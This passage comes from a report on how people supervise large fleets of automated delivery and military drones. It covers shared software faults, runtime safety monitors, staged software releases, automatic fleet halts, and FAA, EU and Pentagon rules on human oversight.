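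The drop in productivity at 15 drones is less informative than it looks, because the site had only 532 inspection points and 15 drones working at the ten-drone rate would have needed 573. The study had only six pilots, so the small differences between 10 and 15 drones also mean very little. Xu and colleagues compared fleet sizes rather than displays, so the study can't show that the model works better than an ordinary screen. They also didn't give every drone the same fault, so they didn't test whether pilots would notice an error shared by the whole fleet.

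Several pilots wanted to group drones, for example by building. Grouping them by software version, route and weather, and counting how many in each group have the same warning, would be more useful for finding shared faults. Suppose a drone drifts off its path on one flight in 100 for unrelated reasons. The chance that four or more of 20 flights drift is about 1 in 23,000, so at 4.5 rounds of 20 flights an hour, 12 hours a day, coincidence would produce this pattern less than once a year. The Melbourne pilot had no message that combined warnings from different drones. Four separate warnings might each look minor, but one message that 4 of 20 drones have drifted would be a good reason to stop launches.

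Drones with the same fault may all give matching readings, so the display also needs an outside reference, such as a weather service or last month's data from the same routes.

Showing uncertainty has a similar limit. Longo describes remote triage systems that estimate from the air how urgently injured people need help, then give the operator a category with a confidence score. In one experiment Longo cites, a drone failed to estimate heart rate in a third of recordings, and movement, dirt and skin tone affected its performance. A single score hides those differences. Longo recommends showing where sensors conflict and marking any value that the software inferred rather than measured. This is better than a percentage, since a model that misclassifies rain as clear air may still report 99% confidence. But more detail can also distract operators, and one pilot turned off FleetScape's scans,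 which were coloured by confidence, to reduce clutter.

Hiding minor warnings reduces clutter, and Ley and Carnaroli (2026) report in *Building Safer Drone Operations* that new control stations suppress low-priority notifications when the operator is busy. This is sensible when the problems are unrelated. But when drones share a fault, twenty minor warnings may be the most important thing on the screen, so the software should count them before hiding them. Good evidence on warning design is scarce, and *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces* notes a lack of systematic research on how pop-up type, training and task difficulty together affect operators' attention.

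### Automation that adapts to a tired operator

Ley and Carnaroli describe a study from November 2025 in the *International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics* that proposed shifting tasks between the operator and the software during a flight. The system estimates how tired the operator is and how hazardous the flight is. It takes over more of the routine monitoring when the operator is tired or overloaded and hands control back when the operator is fresh and the surroundings are complex. The operator still makes any decisions the system hasn't taken over. Ley and Carnaroli don't report any test results.

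There is better evidence that a computer can detect when an operator is about to fail. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that used eye movements to predict when a person supervising simulated drones would fail to prevent damage. Cues based on these predictions halved the damage. The cues directed the person's attention but left the work to them, so the result supports helping operators more than replacing them.

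Taking work away could make some operators less alert. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) compared fully automated cruise flight with cruise flight with automatic thrust switched off. Pilots with the extra task were less drowsy and reacted faster, and their workload did not rise significantly. Supervising 20 drones is a different job, but the result suggests that an operator tired from boredom may need something to do, while one tired from overload needs less. A system that measures only fatigue could respond to both in the same way.

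Fatigue estimates usually require data about the operator's body, such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. Longo expects "function creep", in which an employer collects this data for safety and later uses it to rank staff, decide promotions or discipline people. Operators can't easily refuse, because the request comes from their employer. A model trained on data from neurotypical operators may also wrongly classify others as unfit.

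These objections are serious, and better sensors won't answer them. Longo wants clear limits on how employers use the data and a way for operators to see and contest each shift of control. An organisation could also avoid most of the problem by measuring the work instead of operators' heart rates. It can learn a good deal about workload from the number of unanswered calls and the hours since the last break. Crew rotation and shift limits, which Ley and Carnaroli say the more mature operating organisations already use, need no monitoring of the body.

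When a shared fault makes 20 drones in a connected fleet send warnings at once, the operator's heart rate will probably rise, and the system may classify the operator as overloaded. It would then transfer more decisions to the software that caused the problem. A person should therefore always keep the authority to stop the fleet, and several similar warnings should block any automatic transfer of tasks to that software.

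### Training and planted faults

An operator who has never seen a shared fault in training has to recognise their first one during a real emergency. In a simulator, trainers can give all 20 drones the same error and see whether the operator notices, what they think the cause is, and whether they stop the launches. The operator can also practise the steps for halting launches.

Training once is unlikely to be enough, since operators then go months without seeing a fault. An organisation can also plant faults during ordinary shifts. The software might add a fictitious drone to the screen whose reported position doesn't match its route. The operator decides whether to intervene, the software discards any command sent to that drone, and the system reveals the test as soon as the operator responds. Testers can simulate a fleet-wide fault in the minutes before the first launch of the day, when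 a halt causes little disruption. Nobody should plant false targets in a live armed mission.

The complacency experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues indirectly supports planting faults, which would bring back some of the variation that helped its participants notice malfunctions the automation had missed. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload*, found that the effects on drone operators depend on how often and how badly the automation fails. A schedule of identical, easy faults may therefore teach operators very little about a rare and serious one. Wang and colleagues also suggest that designers consider ways to increase trust in automation. That may help after a failure the system has handled well, but it is the wrong goal for an operator who has just let a planted fault through.

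Planted faults can measure an operator's performance too. An operator who catches only 90% of faults has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 different ones in a row. Catching all 29 is therefore good evidence that an operator catches more than 90% of similar faults. At one planted fault a week, the test takes nearly seven months.

The main risk of planting test faults is that operators dismiss a real fault as a test. If testers plant 52 faults a year and one real shared fault occurs, 98% of the faults that operators see will be tests. Operators therefore need a rule to act on every fault before finding out whether it is real, and managers need to accept the occasional needless halt that results.

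### Reviewing a random sample of flights

A reviewer who examines flights afterwards has more time than anyone in the control centre. The reviewer receives complete records of randomly chosen flights, including the planned and actual routes, independent weather data and any customer complaints. They decide whether the software acted correctly, preferably before seeing its explanation. If they find an error, they can ask engineers to check all the other flights for it.

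If a fault affects a share $p$ of flights, the chance that a random sample of $n$ flights contains at least one case is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a fault that affects 1% of flights, a 95% chance requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so the reviewer has to examine 299 flights. This assumes that they recognise every case they see. If they recognise only half, they need 598. If the records come entirely from the sensor that caused the error, they may never find it.

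The example fleet makes about 1,080 flights in a 12-hour day. Reviewing 299 of them at two minutes each takes about ten hours, so doing this daily would take more than one full-time reviewer. The company could spread the work over a month and review ten flights a day, but the fault would affect about 320 flights in that time. That might be acceptable if the fault makes parcels land a few metres from the right spot, but not if it makes drones pass too close to power lines.

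Reviewers can check far fewer flights if they focus on the conditions in which a fault is likely. Suppose it rains on 5% of flights and the fault affects a fifth of those, or 1% of all flights. A reviewer who looks only at rainy flights needs to check 14 of them for the same 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But this works only if someone suspects rain, so part of the sample should stay random.

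A sample without errors suggests that the fault rate is below 1%, but 1% of the 17,200 daily deliveries that Wing proposed as a maximum for Atlanta would still be 172 bad flights a day.

Reviewers can check the operators' decisions in the same way. Longo recommends that logs record what an operator could see and the reasons available at the time, because a log that shows only the approval makes the operator look responsible for everything. A good review then distinguishes between overload, rule-breaking and reasonable disagreement about the rule. Operators who expect blame for every error will probably report fewer of their own.

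Random review cannot protect against a fault that strikes many aircraft within minutes. If 20 drones come down in ten minutes, the reviewer's findings will arrive too late to save any of them. The sample also covers only conditions in which the fleet has already flown. If an update has a fault that appears only in freezing weather, a reviewer could examine 299 flights in September and find nothing wrong, and the fleet could still lose several drones on the first freezing morning.

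## Engineering safeguards that do not wait for the operator

A reviewer may take weeks to find a fault, and even an alert operator may take minutes. Some faults can destroy an aircraft sooner than that, so a fleet also needs safeguards that act automatically.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fighter dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw this from another jet and radioed him three times to recover, but couldn't move the F-16's controls himself. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

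A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler system that watches an aircraft in flight and takes over at a set limit. Many monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. In this design, a complex controller normally flies the aircraft. A safety controller can do much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively. A decision module passes on the complex controller's commands until the aircraft gets too close to a limit, then switches to the safety controller.

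The switch has to happen before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop. For a drone flying at speed $v$ towards an obstacle, the monitor has to act at a distance of at least

$$d = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t_{\text{delay}}$ is the reaction time of the system and $a$ is how hard the drone can brake. At Wing's cruising speed of 59 miles per hour, with an invented delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, this comes to about 83 metres. A monitor whose sensor sees only 50 metres ahead would detect the obstacle and still hit it.

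The aviation version of this design is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses them. It also separates the boundary the aircraft must never cross from an inner threshold, at which the monitor switches to a recovery function, such as a simple autopilot that climbs or lands.

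F3269 also specifies that the protection applies only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can fix it. If a monitor detects loss of control in any wind but the recovery autopilot can land only in winds up to 8 metres per second, the protection applies only up to that speed. The standard requires designers to work out these limits and keep the aircraft within them.

For a connected fleet, the main advantage of a monitor is that engineers can update the complex software without verifying the monitor again. But a monitor catches only errors that break one of its limits. If the hypothetical rain fault makes 20 drones search too high and too fast, each may still be well within its permitted height and speed. Similarly, a drone can lower a parcel into a swimming pool without breaking any flight limit.

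Monitors can also be too cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for driverless cars in which a simple lidar program looks for obstacles the main vision system has missed. The program has a mathematical guarantee for obstacles that are tall enough for their distance, but its only response is a full stop. In the paper's new design, the monitor first tells the main software which limit its plan violated and requests another plan. It stops the car only if that plan also fails the check.

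The new design also lets the monitor use the main software's lane detector, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under stated conditions, including that the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other's output. But both may read the same sensors, so dirt on a shared lens could cause errors in both.

### Guarded Swarms

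Most monitors are software, so an intruder or a bug in the drone's computer could disable the monitor along with the controller. Guarded Swarms, a design for mixed teams of aerial and ground drones, puts the final safety check in analog circuits outside digital control. The circuits on each vehicle would compare tilt, thrust, distance to obstacles and other quantities with fixed limits, and any one of them could block or reduce a command before it reached the motors.

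So far the design has run only in simulation. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground vehicle with real autopilot software, but used a program in place of the analog circuits. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose putting some of the swarm's coordination rules on a programmable chip, but present only a concept, without a complete prototype or measurements.

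The most useful experiment tested where to apply a guard's veto. The researchers tampered with the program that steers a drone so that it flew towards a building and ignored the guard. When the tampered program was responsible for applying the veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate between that program and the autopilot applied the same guard's veto, the drone stopped about six metres short in all ten runs.

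The simulation also exposed weaknesses in the drones' obstacle sensing and the guard's clock. Two drones collided after a software error sent them to chase the same target. Each drone's only obstacle sensor was a single forward-facing lidar beam, and each approached outside the other's beam. When the researchers held the guard's clock at zero, the guard treated every sensor reading as out of date and grounded a healthy drone. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the guard failed to detect that its sensors had stopped updating. A separate timer on the guard would fix both clock problems, and the planned analog circuits need no clock.

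Ten runs without a collision are also consistent with a true collision rate as high as about 28%. More importantly, the simulated guard shared a computer with the software it was guarding, so the simulation can't test the claim that the guard would survive if an attacker took over the whole computer. An attack drone is supposed to fly into something, so its proximity guard would have to be off during terminal guidance, when a wrong target matters most.

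### Different sensors and different programs

A second sensor helps most when it measures something different. A second lidar may misread the same rain, but rain can't trigger a landing switch. Software that cuts the motors only when both the lidar and the switch detect a landing keeps a false lidar reading alone from stopping them in the air, as one apparently did in Oregon.

If the switch jams open, the drone stays on its pad with the propellers turning. An engineer might add a rule that cuts the motors after ten seconds of lidar readings alone, but that rule would also cut the motors of a drone flying in steady rain, and the drone would fall. Leaving the motors idling and sending someone to the pad would be safer.

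Software can catch some false readings without new hardware. F3269 calls for checks on whether independently measured quantities are consistent with known behaviour. Even a falling drone takes several seconds to reach the ground from 217 feet, so a height reading that drops from 217 feet to zero in a fraction of a second must be wrong. A false reading that drifts down slowly would pass this test, but comparing it with an air-pressure sensor might still reveal the error.

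Engineers can also run several separately written programs and compare their answers. This protects against programming errors only if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program passed 200 trial tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

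The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

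In the same data, a second program was still very useful. Calculations from the published tables show that a randomly chosen program failed about 700 times in a million cases, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, compared with nearly 2,000 under independence. The danger may be smaller than the 13 joint failures suggest, because two programs can fail on the same case with different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch.

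The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. The question has become more practical now that language models can write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Since language models share many errors, several versions from one model are probably less independent than the programs in the experiment.

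A system that compares two programs also needs a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that turned the signals red in that case. A drone can't stop working in flight, so it needs a simple controller that can bring it down safely whichever program is wrong.

### Staged release

Staged release means putting new software on a few aircraft first and widening its use only if no fault appears. The formula for reviewing a random sample of flights applies here too. If a fault appears with probability $q$ on each flight, then $m$ trial flights reveal it with probability

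$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

Suppose the organisation that runs the 20 delivery drones installs an update on two of them, which together make about 108 flights in a 12-hour day.

| Fault appears on | Chance of seeing it in one day | In three days | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100 | 66% | 96% | 3 |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 10% | 28% | 28 |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 277 |

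With monthly updates like Wing's, a trial on this scale that ran long enough to probably catch a one-in-1,000 fault would barely finish before the next update. Putting the update on more drones would shorten the trial but expose more of the fleet to any fault.

Knight and Leveson's programs show how easily faulty software can pass testing. The median program failed on 97 cases in a million, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 98% of the time. The worst program failed on nearly 1% of the cases and still had about a 14% chance of passing.

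The formula can also mislead because $q$ depends on the conditions. If rain triggers the fault and the trial is dry, $q$ is zero and the trial won't reveal it, however long it lasts. The organisation can count trial flights separately for rain, frost, high wind and darkness, and let only the old version fly in any condition where the new one has too few flights. This works only for conditions that someone has thought of, and apparently nobody had thought of crossing the date line for the F-22s.

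Staged release still limits the damage from a fault that the trial misses, provided the fault is triggered while few drones have the update. This is a good reason to widen the release slowly, and perhaps to leave a few drones on the old version for some time after. Those drones, however, go without whatever the update was meant to fix.

Trials can't establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot measure the reliability that life-critical software needs. Commercial aviation rules require some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years for the 20-drone fleet. Delivery drones may not need to meet that standard, but the calculation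 shows why a trial without failures can't replace a monitor.

### Halting the fleet after one loss or two

An automatic fleet halt stops launches without waiting for anyone to decide. The simplest trigger is the unexplained loss of an aircraft. Stopping after one loss saves more aircraft but causes more needless stoppages than waiting for a second.

Suppose the example fleet loses one drone in every 50,000 flights to unrelated causes that nobody can immediately explain. At 1,080 flights a day, that is about eight losses a year. The table compares halting the fleet after one loss with halting it after two losses on the same day. It assumes that the halt takes effect immediately and that engineers remove the shared fault before flights resume.

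| | Halt after one loss | Halt after two in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stoppages | About 8 a year | About 1 in 12 years |
| Drones lost to a fault on 1 flight in 100 | 1 | About 2 |
| Drones lost to a fault on 1 flight in 5,000 | 1 | About 11 |

If the fleet has one shared fault a year, the stricter rule saves about one drone for every eight needless stoppages. For a parcel company, an hour's stoppage delays around 90 deliveries, so eight would delay about 720. Those delays seem justified if a falling drone could kill someone, but they might not be if the drones weigh very little or fly over empty fields.

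Waiting for two losses on one day is much worse with the rarer fault, because the losses usually fall on different days. A better two-loss rule would count losses over several weeks and compare the software version, route and weather for each.

These figures overstate the benefit of the one-loss rule because they assume that engineers always find the cause during the halt. If they find nothing and flights resume, the fault is still there and the halt has achieved little. If they find the cause half the time, the number of needless stoppages for each drone saved doubles to about 16. The rule is therefore most useful when a quick inspection is likely to reveal the cause, as it probably would have in Tolleson.

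The trigger also has to distinguish a lost aircraft from a lost signal. If one flight in 2,000 briefly loses its link and the software counts each dropped link as a lost aircraft, the fleet will halt about 200 times a year. Waiting a minute for the drone to reconnect would avoid many of these halts, and only one or two more drones would take off in that time.

### Holding drones on the ground

An automatic halt, like a safety observer, should normally stop launches without recalling the drones already in the air. A drone on its pad can't fall on anyone, and if the alarm was false, the company can release it a few minutes later. A command for all airborne drones to land immediately is much harder to undo. In the example, eight false alarms a year, each with 20 drones in the air, would cause 160 unplanned landings, many in places nobody had checked.

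Landing may also trigger the fault, as it may have in Oregon. If the cause is unknown and the batteries allow it, the organisation could land one drone on empty ground while the others wait. If it lands safely, that is some evidence that the others can too.

Sometimes staying in the air is more dangerous than ending the flight, for example when the wind is rising or someone is transmitting false GPS signals. Ending a flight early is also reasonable where the ground below is known to be empty. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a German cargo-drone project in which the monitor terminates the flight if the aircraft crosses its geofence, so that it can't reach a populated area. Terminating a flight over a city could cause the kind of accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

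### When the guard fails too

Each of these safeguards can share the fault it is meant to catch. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design for drones in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. The design protects against a bug in the complex controller but not against a false height reading that reaches both controllers.

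Even a small overlap between the causes of controller errors and monitor failures can remove most of the monitor's benefit, much as in the beta-factor model. Suppose the complex controller makes a dangerous error on one flight in 10,000 and the monitor independently misses one error in 100. Then one flight in a million goes wrong. If 10% of the errors come from a sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, about 11 flights in a million go wrong. Using the model's own confidence as the monitor is worse because, as *GURU* points out, it shares all the model's blind spots.

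A halt command can also fail to arrive. Requiring a fresh permission for every launch is safer than relying on a stop message, because a drone that loses its link then stays on the ground. Guarded Swarms uses a similar rule for missions, where each human authorisation expires after 15 seconds. However, anyone who jams the link can then ground the fleet, which a police force or an army may not be able to accept.

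Finally, identical guards on every drone can create a new shared fault. In an early version of the Guarded Swarms simulation, the guards and the sensors used different clocks, so every reading looked out of date and the guards froze the whole fleet. Such a freeze would be an expensive nuisance on the ground and could be a disaster over a crowd. Organisations should therefore release monitor updates in stages too, and avoid updating the monitor and the controller at the same time.

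### What people still have to judge

F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function, as test pilots often do for experimental aircraft. This makes sense for one aircraft with one attentive pilot. But the standard also requires designers to account for the whole time from sensor reading to completed recovery, and an operator receiving alerts from 20 drones at once would often be too slow. People are more useful for decisions that can take minutes, once the automatic safeguards have stabilized the situation.

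The hardest of these questions is whether an unfamiliar event is one accident or the first of many. In the halt example, the fleet has about eight unrelated losses and one shared fault a year, so a single unexplained loss has about an 11% chance of having a shared cause. A second loss on the same day raises that chance to about 92%. An operator who waits for the second loss will usually be right that the cause is shared, but the fleet will have lost another aircraft by then.

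Other evidence can change the odds before then. If half of the shared faults first appear on the day after a monthly update, a loss on one of those 12 days has about a 66% chance of being the first of many. Software can make this adjustment if someone has programmed it to account for updates. A person can also use evidence that nobody planned for, such as a call from a crane operator or a photograph of an undamaged drone lying in a puddle.

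People also have to decide when flights resume. If a search after the halt finds nothing, but lasted only an hour and covered only dry weather, it is weak evidence that the loss was random. The organisation could resume with a few drones, in conditions unlike those of the loss, and treat those flights as another trial. A monitor cannot decide how much risk to accept in that trial, which depends on who is below the drones.

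## What civil and military rules require of the human supervisor

Regulators and armed forces decide whether anyone has to be available to make judgments like these. Their rules can be compared by asking who must be able to intervene, over how many aircraft, with what information, and what must happen after a fault that other aircraft may share. Most of the rules cover in some detail who must be able to intervene, but very few cover what must happen after such a fault.

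### Part 107: one pilot, one aircraft

Since August 2016, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones have barred anyone from piloting more than one drone at a time. The pilot needs a working control link even when the drone flies a fully programmed route. The National Academies call this link an inherent requirement for safe operation because the pilot must be able to step in.

The pilot also has to keep the drone in sight. According to the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), this preserves the old aviation principle that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft. Watching the drone also helps the pilot detect systematic errors, since the drone's faults don't affect the pilot's eyesight. Someone watching the Oregon drones in the rain could have seen that they were about 200 feet up, regardless of what the lidar reported, though nobody could have restarted the motors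 in time.

The FAA can waive both limits, and it has issued thousands of Part 107 waivers of various kinds. In Wing's 100-drone waiver, visual observers and an on-screen data display replace the pilot's own view of each drone. The pilot still has a duty to intervene but has less independent evidence for deciding when to do so.

One sentence in Part 107 could apply to a shared fault. Nobody may continue a flight if they know, or have reason to know, that the drone is no longer in a safe condition to fly. The crash of an identical drone four minutes earlier probably should count as a reason to know if both drones are running the same software in the same weather, as in Oregon, but probably shouldn't if the first drone hit a bird. Under the rule, the pilot has to decide, and may not have heard about the first crash.

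Accident reports come too late to help with that decision. Part 107 pilots have ten days to file them, and in that time a fleet flying as often as the 20 delivery drones would make another 10,800 flights.

### Exemptions for delivery companies

Part 107 doesn't let the FAA waive the line-of-sight rule for companies that carry other people's goods for pay, so Wing's 100-drone waiver excluded such flights. Delivery companies therefore need an air carrier certificate and their own exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft.

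The legal basis for these exemptions has been Section 44807 of the US aviation code. In April 2026, the FAA explained how it would also use a newer power, Section 927 of its 2024 reauthorization act. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority*, a Section 927 waiver, unlike an exemption, does not require the company and the FAA to show that the operation would benefit the public. It can also cover any FAA regulation. As with an exemption, the company has to show that its flights would not adversely affect safety or would be as safe as flights under the ordinary rule.

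The FAA listed four considerations for deciding who is eligible, and meeting one can be enough. They include tests with little effect on the public, infrequent but valuable work such as search and rescue, and new kinds of operation. None of these three is about how well a person can supervise the drones, which comes up in the safety analysis, if at all.

Under either route, the conditions in the company's own approval set the operator's duties. The FAA can therefore fit the conditions to the aircraft. A company with a good weather feed and a quick way to stop launches can reasonably have more drones per operator than one without them. The disadvantage is that two companies flying the same model of drone may have different duties after the same fault.

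The FAA decided to write a general rule because the conditions in its case-by-case approvals had become increasingly similar.

### Part 108 and the flight coordinator

That rule, Part 108, would cover routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). On 3 December 2026, AVweb reported that the White House's regulatory review office had been examining the final version since 10 July and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. The final rule may differ from the proposal on any of the points below.

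Part 108 would eliminate the pilot of each aircraft. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies with an operating certificate would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, security and staff training, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate. In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA argued that the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention", partly because nobody is aboard to take responsibility for the flight.

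DroneUp, a delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term. If the coordinator role stays, DroneUp wants coordinators' training to match the FAA's requirements for staff in air-ambulance control centres. Pilots of crewed aircraft have also objected to the relaxed training and oversight, according to Flying magazine.

A pilot certificate seems to me fairly weak protection against a shared fault. Part 107 pilots qualify by written exam, without a flying test. A coordinator who has practised spotting the same error across 20 drones would probably do better than a certified pilot who hasn't. DroneUp's point about accountability is stronger, because people who can lose a certificate have a personal reason to refuse an unsafe launch, even when their employer wants the parcels delivered.

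The proposal would also limit coordinators to giving high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The firm says industry groups think this effectively rules out traditional piloting. Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the coordinator to a pilot in command with limited access to the controls.

This makes sense for one person supervising 20 drones, because nobody can steer that many by hand. But every available command depends on software that may be faulty. If the landing software cuts the motors in rain, "land" and "return home" can both end in a crash. A coordinator would need at least one command that avoids the faulty function, such as one that sends the drones to hold somewhere dry while engineers look for the cause. The simple backup controller that runtime monitors use could also serve this purpose if the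 coordinator could select it.

The fact sheet's only line on the number of aircraft is that the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones on a case-by-case basis. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the proposal inconsistent on this point. It would allow one supervisor to oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones in some situations but would be more restrictive in others, notably under some permits. The number of drones per operator would therefore still depend largely on individual approvals.

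A company's other obligations would depend partly on the size of its fleet. Lower-risk operations would need only a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. The proposed limit for a package-delivery permit is 100 aircraft, so the example fleet of 20 could fly without a safety management system, the requirement most likely to make somebody look for shared faults.

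### Which faults companies would have to report

Part 108 would require much more reporting than Part 107. Companies would tell the FAA about unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, security breaches that lead to loss of control, and any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage. They would also report each drone's make, model and flight hours, so the FAA could calculate failure rates for a model across several companies.

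The Oregon shutdowns would almost certainly qualify as loss of control if they happened in ordinary service. The Tolleson collisions would probably qualify too, since both drones lost communication. But many systematic errors would not appear on the list. If a bad map sent 50 parcels to the wrong gardens, each drone would have stayed under control, in communication and inside its permitted area, and might have caused no damage. The same is true of search drones that fly too fast in fine rain and miss the people they are looking for.

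The proposal also recognises a new shared dependency, because companies would use automated data services to keep their drones apart and several could rely on the same one. A single fault in that service could affect fleets with different aircraft and operators. The FAA would approve these services, companies would report service failures, and the services would keep records of their software revisions. Manufacturers would keep configuration records and continuing safety data.

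Records like these would make it much easier to identify, after a loss, which other drones have the same software, but they wouldn't stop those drones from flying in the meantime. The fact sheet has no requirement for staged release or for a fleet halt after an unexplained loss, though the FAA could presumably add either as a condition of a certificate.

### Europe's risk assessment and AI rules

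European regulators base their requirements on the risk of the operation. A company that wants to fly a drone beyond sight over a town generally needs an authorisation, and it can support its application with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method accepted by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The company estimates the danger to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then estimates the danger of meeting other aircraft. Together these estimates give a level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence about matters such as the drone's design, the crew's training and the displays the crew uses.

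This is a sensible way to decide how much supervision a flight needs, but it is less suited to shared faults because it measures average risk. The method aims for roughly one death on the ground per million flight hours. The 20 example drones, each flying 12 hours a day, would take about 11 years to reach a million hours. One death every 11 years would meet the target, but so would a shared fault that killed five people at once every 57 years. The beta-factor example had the same problem.

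SORA requires companies to consider outside services, such as satellite navigation, and at higher levels it sets demanding requirements for software design. These requirements should prevent some shared faults, but they don't cover what an operator should do when one still occurs.

EU Regulation 376/2014 on occurrence reporting requires aviation organisations to analyse the occurrences they collect and identify the hazards behind single occurrences or groups of them. It seems to cover drone operations that need an authorisation. If two drones crashed in Europe as Amazon's did, the company would therefore have to investigate whether the crashes had the same cause, but it would not have to do so before the next launch.

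EASA's 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning in aviation, sorts systems by how much authority a person keeps. At level 1, the software assists a person who makes the decisions. At level 2, the software decides and acts while a person directs or supervises it. At level 3A, the person has limited authority and steps in when an alert requires it, and at level 3B nobody supervises. A control centre in which operators mostly respond to alerts looks closest to 3A, at least if machine learning makes the decisions. But the paper's detailed guidance stops at level 2, so it is less useful for the fleets that depend most on alerts.

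Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is probably the best-known rule on human oversight. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override their output, and stop them in a safe state. The design must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias.

The EU AI Act lists the design and production of unmanned aircraft among the areas that already have their own EU safety law. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of such an aircraft. Instead, the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. A delivery drone's navigation software would therefore fall under aviation law.

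Other software on the same aircraft may fall directly under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. If a police drone carried a system that identifies people by their faces, the Act would treat that system as high-risk because of what it does. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Even where it applies, Article 14 would leave some of the hardest questions to designers. It doesn't specify whether a stop button should stop one drone or every drone with the same software. Supervisors also need more than an awareness of automation bias, because they still have only 40 seconds per flight.

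### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

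The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it doesn't require manual control. A commander may be able to satisfy the policy by choosing the area, time and type of target, then launching a weapon that finds individual targets itself. In the terms used for drone missions, that can mean a person makes one decision and then fully delegates target selection.

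Flexible rules on human judgment help when there is little time to act. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile over open sea, and requiring someone to approve each shot could lead to deaths without protecting any civilians. But under flexible rules, two reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether the same drone leaves its operator enough room for judgment. A minimum standard would be easier to check. For example, it could require the operator to see a recent image of the target from a source other than the software that labelled it.

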